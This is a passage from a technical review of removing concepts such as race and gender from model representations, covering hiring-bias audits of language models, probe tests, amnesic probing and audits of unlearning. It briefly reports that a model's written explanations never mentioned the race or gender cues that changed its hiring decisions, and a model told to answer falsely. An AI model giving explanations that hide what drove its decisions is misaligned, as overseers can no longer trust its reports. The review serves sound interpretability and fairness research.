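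The strength of the signal varies across datasets and attributes. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.986 for predicting patient groups across eleven combinations of medical dataset and attribute. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks accurately predicted age and sex, but not race, from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their limited ability to predict race seemed to come from other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups. In such a case, the network has proxies for race but no separate race signal to delete.

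Evidence that diagnoses depend on the race signal is mixed. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* reports an experiment in which researchers trained 125 networks to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, varying how strongly each encoded race. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to have more unequal error rates (a correlation of 0.47), and some of the fairer networks diagnosed as well as the original. This is better evidence than finding that a single network encodes race, because the researchers changed the encoding and observed the effect on decisions.

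*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that being able to predict a group from a representation does not by itself explain unequal performance. It also shows that removing all group information can make errors unequal when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose 40 of 100 patients in group A are ill and 20 of 100 in group B. If the decisions contain no information about the group, the classifier must flag the same number in each, say 30. At best, it misses 10 of the 40 ill patients in group A, and in group B it finds all 20 but wrongly flags 10 healthy people.

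Deleting features that predict both the protected attribute and the outcome can also make little difference. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* found little overlap between the features of pathology reports that predicted cancer site and those that predicted race. Removing the overlapping features changed F1 by at most 1.1 percentage points in the three largest racial groups.

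### Language models that screen job applicants

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited the representations of race and gender inside language models and measured the effect on hiring decisions. They gave the models pairs of résumés that differed only in cues such as the applicant's name, and asked whether to invite the applicant to an interview. They instructed the models in every prompt not to discriminate.

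In simple prompts, the four open models tested treated Black and White applicants almost equally. Adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture raised the difference in Mistral Small 24B's interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. Across all models and prompts, differences reached 12 points, and where bias appeared it consistently favoured Black and female applicants. Removing the diversity-related phrases from one company's description did not change this.

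The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and none of the explanations mentioned either.

In another test, Karvonen and Marks made the résumés anonymous and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. Removing names would therefore not have prevented the bias. The colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige, so this test alone cannot prove that the models were responding to race.

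For the internal edit, the researchers took the difference between the model's average representations for two groups in a separate set of artificial prompts. They rescaled it to get a direction u of length 1, and then edited the representation v of every token at every layer:

v ← v − (u·v − b) u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' average values along u. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, the edit gives every token a value of 2. Setting the value to zero instead badly damaged the Gemma 3 models, so the choice of constant mattered here too.

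After the edit, differences in interview rates were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked for the college cue, although the researchers had found the direction using explicit signs of race such as names. This supports their view that the models had inferred race from the college. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than half a point in Gemma 2 27B and Mistral, by 1.1 points in Gemma 3 27B and by 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B.

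This is strong evidence that an edit can stop decisions from depending on particular cues, even if the model still has information about race. The prompt still contains the college's name, and Karvonen and Marks say the edit need not erase everything the model represents about race or gender. Their tests covered two racial groups and two genders and usually left out detailed job descriptions.

### Later audits of hiring bias

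Research in 2026 has retested models for bias more than it has retested the effect of removing a protected attribute. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of bias had reversed between generations. Where newer models had a significant racial gap, it favoured Black-coded names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while models released since 2024 favoured women or showed no gap.

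The direction of bias also depends on the system. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites Wilson and Caliskan's audit of systems that rank résumés by comparing representations. The systems favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons. One model can also favour different groups in different decisions. According to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), language models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé but recommended paying her less. An engineer who checked only hiring rates after editing a model could miss a remaining pay gap.

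*PopResume* (2026) criticizes the usual test, in which researchers insert a name into a fixed résumé. This breaks the natural links between race or gender and the rest of the résumé, so the test measures the effect of the name but misses disparities that arise through other details, such as career breaks. De-Arteaga and colleagues drew a similar distinction. Swapping the pronouns in a biography shows what the classifier would predict for the same text with different pronouns, but not what it would predict if the person had been of the other gender, since much else in the text might then differ.

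### Bias in representations and bias in decisions

A classifier may use only part of the information in its representation. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021), an attacker predicted a protected attribute with 85.6% accuracy from an ordinary classifier's last hidden layer, but with 70.1% accuracy from its output. The hidden-layer figure measures what another classifier could learn about the attribute from the representation, while the output figure is closer to what the decisions reveal about it.

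Researchers have also compared scores for stereotypes in representations with bias in decisions. A common score, WEAT, measures associations such as whether men's names are closer to career words and women's names to family words. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, compared WEAT with unequal error rates in several tasks and languages. The two correlated positively only in very restricted settings, and in many cases the correlation was negative or absent.

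Later work found that the result depends on how well the two measures match. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the decision tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but weak or absent for detecting hate speech. At a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun test still showed an F1 difference of about 0.1. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation from earlier work disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the representation score came from a different dataset than the decisions. A low score is therefore weak evidence of fair decisions, especially if it was measured on different words or texts than the decisions were.

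*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent language models with Chilean surnames. Each model divided 100 points among levels of social status for a surname. The models gave surnames associated with the elite between 6 and 62 more high-status points than common surnames. They also scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid whose profiles were identical except for the name.

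In five of the eight models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the strongest association, the effect of an elite surname on these scores was reliably smaller than 0.1 standard deviations. This shows that a model can associate a name with status without using that association in a decision. The overall correlation between association and decision bias (0.20) is less informative, because it covers only eight models, whose decisions were so similar that there was little bias to predict.

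### Using the attribute openly

An engineer who wants equal treatment by some measurable standard can use the attribute to enforce it. Hardt, Price and Srebro, who rejected fairness through unawareness in 2016, proposed setting a different decision threshold for each group so that qualified people have the same chance of success. In the surgeon example, lowering the threshold for women until the classifier recognised 71% of female surgeons would restore their share of recognised surgeons to 14.6%. The lower threshold would also misclassify more women in other occupations as surgeons.

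*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) analyzes 133 models for X-rays, skin images and retinal images, and traces group differences to using one threshold for everybody. If that is the cause, deleting race or gender from the representation would not address it directly.

In medicine, the attribute may also be relevant to the diagnosis. *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* describes a network that receives the patient's age and sex along with an electrocardiogram, and is penalized during training for unequal performance. Adversarial removal had the lowest F1 (0.81) of the fairness methods compared, which the researchers attribute to the loss of useful physiological information. They designed the demographic-aware network themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

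Thresholds that depend on gender or race are harder to justify in hiring. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that organisations may delete gender indicators to comply with the law, and such laws may also rule out separate thresholds. Ghili and colleagues propose a compromise that uses the attribute in training but hides it when the model makes decisions.

Sometimes a model is unfair because of what it is meant to predict. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care. It measured illness by the cost of a patient's care and underestimated the needs of Black patients. Replacing that measure substantially increased the share of Black patients selected. Deleting race from the representation would have left the wrong target in place, and researchers need records of race to detect such an error.

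## How can one test whether a concept is gone?

A test can prove that information about a concept remains, but it can't prove that none does, because a different test might still find some. Probes measure what a classifier can read from a representation. Behavioural tests measure whether the model uses the concept, and restoration tests measure whether it could use it again. The table lists the main tests, roughly in order of how much passing each one shows.

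| Test | Question | Blind spot | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the data used to fit the eraser | Did the edit equalise the group averages? | New data, nonlinear traces, leakage within label groups | The code works |
| Linear probe on new data | Can a linear classifier read the concept from other inputs? | Nonlinear traces, leakage within label groups | The linear classifiers tried learn little from the representation alone |
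| Nonlinear probe on new data | Can a flexible classifier read it? | Classifiers nobody tried, leakage within label groups | The flexible classifiers tried learn little from the representation alone |
| Probe within groups that share a permitted label | Does the representation add to what the label reveals? | Classifiers nobody tried, groups too small to test | No sign of conditional leakage |
| Behaviour on the task | Do the model's answers depend on the concept? | Information the model does not use at present | The frozen model does not act on the concept in the tested cases |
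| Restoration or brief retraining | Can the model start using the concept again? | Recovery methods nobody tried | The attempted recovery failed |

Running a linear probe on the data used to fit the eraser only checks for programming errors, since LEACE guarantees an AUROC of 0.5 there. On new data the group averages differ slightly, because the eraser was fitted to a sample. He and colleagues show that when the concept signal is strong, the squared size of this difference (after rescaling the data) is proportional to d/n, where d is the length of the representation and n is the number of fitting examples.

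Probing within label groups matters because a release can pass audits of the whole population and still leak, as the chest X-rays did. A linear probe that receives the label as an extra input can miss a concept that raises a number in one group and lowers it in the other, because the probe applies one direction to both groups. Averaging AUROCs across groups can also hide a signal. For example, 0.7 and 0.3 average 0.5, although reversing the scores in the second group would give 0.7 in both.

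### Training a new probe after the edit

Many studies train a probe, delete its direction and check how the model's answers change. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether this deletion removes the information. The models were small networks that tracked a property of a string as they read it, such as how deeply its brackets were nested or whether it had contained an odd number of ones. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited representations, and the new probe matched the original's accuracy in every case checked. For one bracket model, accuracy was 100% before and after.

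Suppose a representation stores the concept y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the model relies on the first copy, its answers get much worse although y is still there, whereas a model that relies on the second copy gives the same answers as before, even though it needs the concept. Neither result shows whether the model could do without the concept.

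Jiang then used INLP to delete up to 100 of the 128 directions, which showed that the models had depended on the deleted information. On parity and a task about combining permutations, deleting one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the larger set removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above guessing in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while deleting random directions removed at most 4%.

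A new probe isn't always the right test. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, point out that someone studying a finished model wants to know whether it already uses a property, not whether further training could teach it to. A hospital that shares representations, however, needs to know whether a new classifier could recover the property, because the recipients will train their own.

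### Probes that learn the answer themselves

A probe may succeed because it learned the concept from its own training data, not because the model represents it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this on ELMo, an early language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. Nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to represent these tags, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

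| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same network could learn an almost arbitrary labelling of words nearly as well. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit memorisation, did not reliably help. Accounting for accuracy on random tags can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between real and random tags was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

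*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags can come only from the probe. Its own method reached 74.5% on random tags, despite appearing highly selective in the paper's other tests. A representation also helps with this task if it makes each word's identity easy to read.

Control tasks matter for claims about what a model has learned, but much less for privacy. If an attacker can recover a deleted concept by memorising which words go with it, the information has leaked, even if the model never represented the concept itself.

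Shuffling labels within groups gives a more targeted control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run would produce the right answer. Early states worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and label but broke any other link between state and label. Probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUROC than probes trained on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. An audit of an eraser can likewise shuffle the concept's labels among inputs that share a permitted label.

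### Information that a probe misses

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. In one of Jiang's training runs, INLP deleted 23 directions from the last layer of a parity model. A new linear probe then scored 51.4%, close to chance, but the model still solved the task. Since no later layer could have recomputed the answer, the edited representation must still have contained it in a form that the linear probe could not detect.

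A probe may also read the wrong token. Many probes read only the representation of a text's last token. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the changes such a probe predicted with the actual effects of ablating single features. The probe often predicted little or no change for features that did affect the output. Nearly all of these features (130 of 131 in one group) were never active at the last token.

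### Amnesic probing and its controls

Elazar and colleagues deleted linguistic properties from BERT, a method they call amnesic probing. The resulting drop in word-prediction accuracy barely correlated (0.085) with how well a probe could read the property, though they tested only six properties.

A drop in accuracy after deletion can also come from general damage or from the loss of correlated information. Elazar and colleagues tested for general damage by deleting an equal number of random directions. They tested for the loss of correlated information by giving BERT the true labels back as extra numbers and retraining the layer that used them. If the labels restore accuracy, the missing property is enough to explain the drop.

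Both controls raised doubts about dependency relations, the grammatical links between words. Deleting them with INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test with erasers that need far fewer projections. Mean projection deletes the direction between each class's average and the average of the rest. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any edit.

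| Eraser | Projections | Relations deleted | Random directions deleted | Relations deleted, labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| INLP, repeated | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |

In the repeated INLP test, random directions did more damage than the chosen ones, so the collapse is not evidence about dependency relations. The same happened for one of the other two properties tested. With LEACE, the drop was 7 points instead of 87, but still much larger than the drop from random directions. BERT does seem to use the relations, but much less than the original figure suggests. It may use them somewhat more than the LEACE figure suggests, since LEACE leaves nonlinear traces.

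Removing random directions controls for the size of an edit but not for correlation between concepts. Kumar and colleagues showed that INLP can delete a correlated concept that removing a random direction would barely affect. Giving the model back the deleted concept's labels is a better check for this, but the retrained layer may use them to compensate for the loss of other information.

### What a truth probe reads and what changes the answer

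*Decodability is Not Causality* compared the features a probe reads with the features that drive behaviour. The researchers told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions falsely, with "True" or "False". A linear probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in the feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

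The researchers then ablated 16 features at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Ablated | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Features that ranked high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features the answer was most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Features chosen by direction and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
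| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Editing 54 features from both lists changed 27% of answers. Editing the features closest to the probe's direction shifted the probe's output three times as much but changed half as many answers. An engineer who checked this second edit with the same probe would overestimate its effect on the model.

The probe was of some use as a guide. Deleting its whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, and using 16 features chosen with their activity taken into account gave almost the same result. The mistake was to choose features by their direction alone. The changes did not make the model more honest. In one test, 86 of 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The main results cover one model, one layer and one kind of question.

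### Suppressed or deleted?

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether image classifiers that had apparently forgotten a class could recognise it again. They fine-tuned a network on two sets of photographs, then applied 12 unlearning methods, which aim to remove the influence of chosen training data. The network had to forget birds from one set and petrol pumps from the other.

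The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features specific to birds and 40 specific to petrol pumps. They showed the same photograph to the original and the edited network and changed each chosen feature in the edited one to

edited value + 10 × (original value − edited value)

If later layers then produced the forgotten answer, Jang and colleagues concluded that the method had suppressed the class rather than deleted it. By this test, 8 of the 12 methods only suppressed it, because restoration raised accuracy on the forgotten class above 80% at one or more layers in both sets. With one method, SCRUB, accuracy on birds rose from 6% to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning is among the eight, but it had never fully forgotten birds, since its accuracy was 46.9% before restoration. EU-K, which resets layers, stayed at 0% throughout.

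The multiplier of 10 makes these results hard to interpret. If a feature has a value of 2 in the original network and 0.5 in the edited one, the formula sets it to 15.5, almost eight times the original value. The signal also comes from a network that still recognises birds, so the test may add the very information it is meant to detect.

A result from Jang and colleagues adds to this suspicion. They retrained the pretrained network without any photographs of birds, and restoration still produced the answer "bird" 99.6% of the time. They plausibly conclude that features from pretraining had survived. But this network had never learned to connect those features with the label "bird", so such a strong signal may simply have forced the answer.

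Their main control was to ablate the chosen features in the original network. This lowered accuracy on the forgotten class by 83 to 99 points and changed accuracy on the other classes by about half a point at most. The features were therefore specific to the class, but that does not show that the recovery was. Showing this would require at least three further controls:

- Restore random features, or another class's features, at the same strength. The forgotten class should not return.
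- Add the bird signal to photographs of trucks. If the network calls them birds too, the signal is supplying the answer.
- Use a multiplier of 1, which restores the original values and no more.

Shi and colleagues used a random-feature control of this kind for image generators. Samanta and colleagues instead restored a saved bias, which also avoids the problem. The bias is the same for every input, so it carries no information about which inputs contain the concept.

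Failure to recover a class is ambiguous too. EU-K's reset layers may no longer be able to use bird features that earlier layers still compute. Brief retraining would help test this, but it needs a comparison with a network that was never trained on the class, since any network can learn to recognise birds from enough labelled photographs.

### Measuring collateral damage

A matrix can show what each deletion does to every other concept. Each row stands for a deleted concept, each column for a measured one, and each cell gives the loss in a probe's accuracy. *SAEBench* computes such a matrix before reducing it to one score. Mueller and colleagues built one for steering and scored it by row, which gives the selectivity described earlier, and by column. The column score divides a concept's response to its own feature by its total response to the features of other concepts. Its average ranged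 from 0.23 to 0.76 across their autoencoders, so concepts usually responded more to other concepts' features combined than to their own.

The numbers in this example are invented. Each cell shows the loss in percentage points, followed in brackets by the loss from a random edit of equal size.

| Deleted concept | Gender | Profession | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 34 (2) | 9 (3) | 2 (2) |
| Profession | 11 (6) | 45 (8) | 7 (7) |
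| Tense | 1 (1) | 2 (2) | 30 (1) |

Deleting profession lowers accuracy on tense by 7 points, but so does a random edit, so the loss comes from the size of the edit. Deleting gender lowers accuracy on profession by 9 points, 6 more than a random edit does, which suggests a specific connection between the two. The diagonal, where the probe tests for the deleted concept, has to be compared with guessing. If the gender probe started at 85% and guessing gives 50%, a loss of 34 points leaves the probe 1 point above guessing.

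A profession probe trained on data in which gender and profession are correlated may rely on gender, so the connection between the two could be in the model or only in the probes. Canby and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by training their probes on separate data in which the measured properties are independent.

A single number can hide damage that the full matrix shows. The targeted probe perturbation score described earlier is higher for deleting profession (36) than for deleting gender (28.5), even though deleting profession does more damage elsewhere (18 points in total, against 11). *The Signs Were Always There* notes that because this score is a difference between losses, a method can raise it by editing more. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, also found the score noisy. With 50 features ablated, one autoencoder averaged 0.094 over five runs, and two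 autoencoders would have to differ by 0.083 to be reliably told apart from one run of each. With 500 features the noise was smaller, but the score fell as autoencoders were trained more.

Random edits can do a lot of damage. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a language model to suppress 64 directions in each of three layers. When the directions were chosen for their link to hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, accuracy on questions about that subject fell from 43.0% to 26.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Suppressing random directions instead lowered it to 32.4%, a drop about two thirds as large. General knowledge fell from 64.6% to 60.3% with the chosen directions and to 62.2% with random ones.

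"Equal size" can mean an equal number of directions or an equally strong effect on the representation. In a later test with weaker suppression, Seo and Kim adjusted the random edit so that its initial effect on the representations was as strong as the chosen edit's. The random edit then lowered accuracy on cyberattacks slightly more (to 40.5%, against 41.2% for the chosen edit) and did slightly more damage to general knowledge.

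Multiple-choice accuracy also did not show how often the strongly edited models failed to write an answer. When Seo and Kim asked them to write answers to 100 questions about cyberattacks, 91% of the responses were empty with the chosen directions and 90% with random ones. A damage matrix for a language model therefore also needs a column for the share of valid answers.
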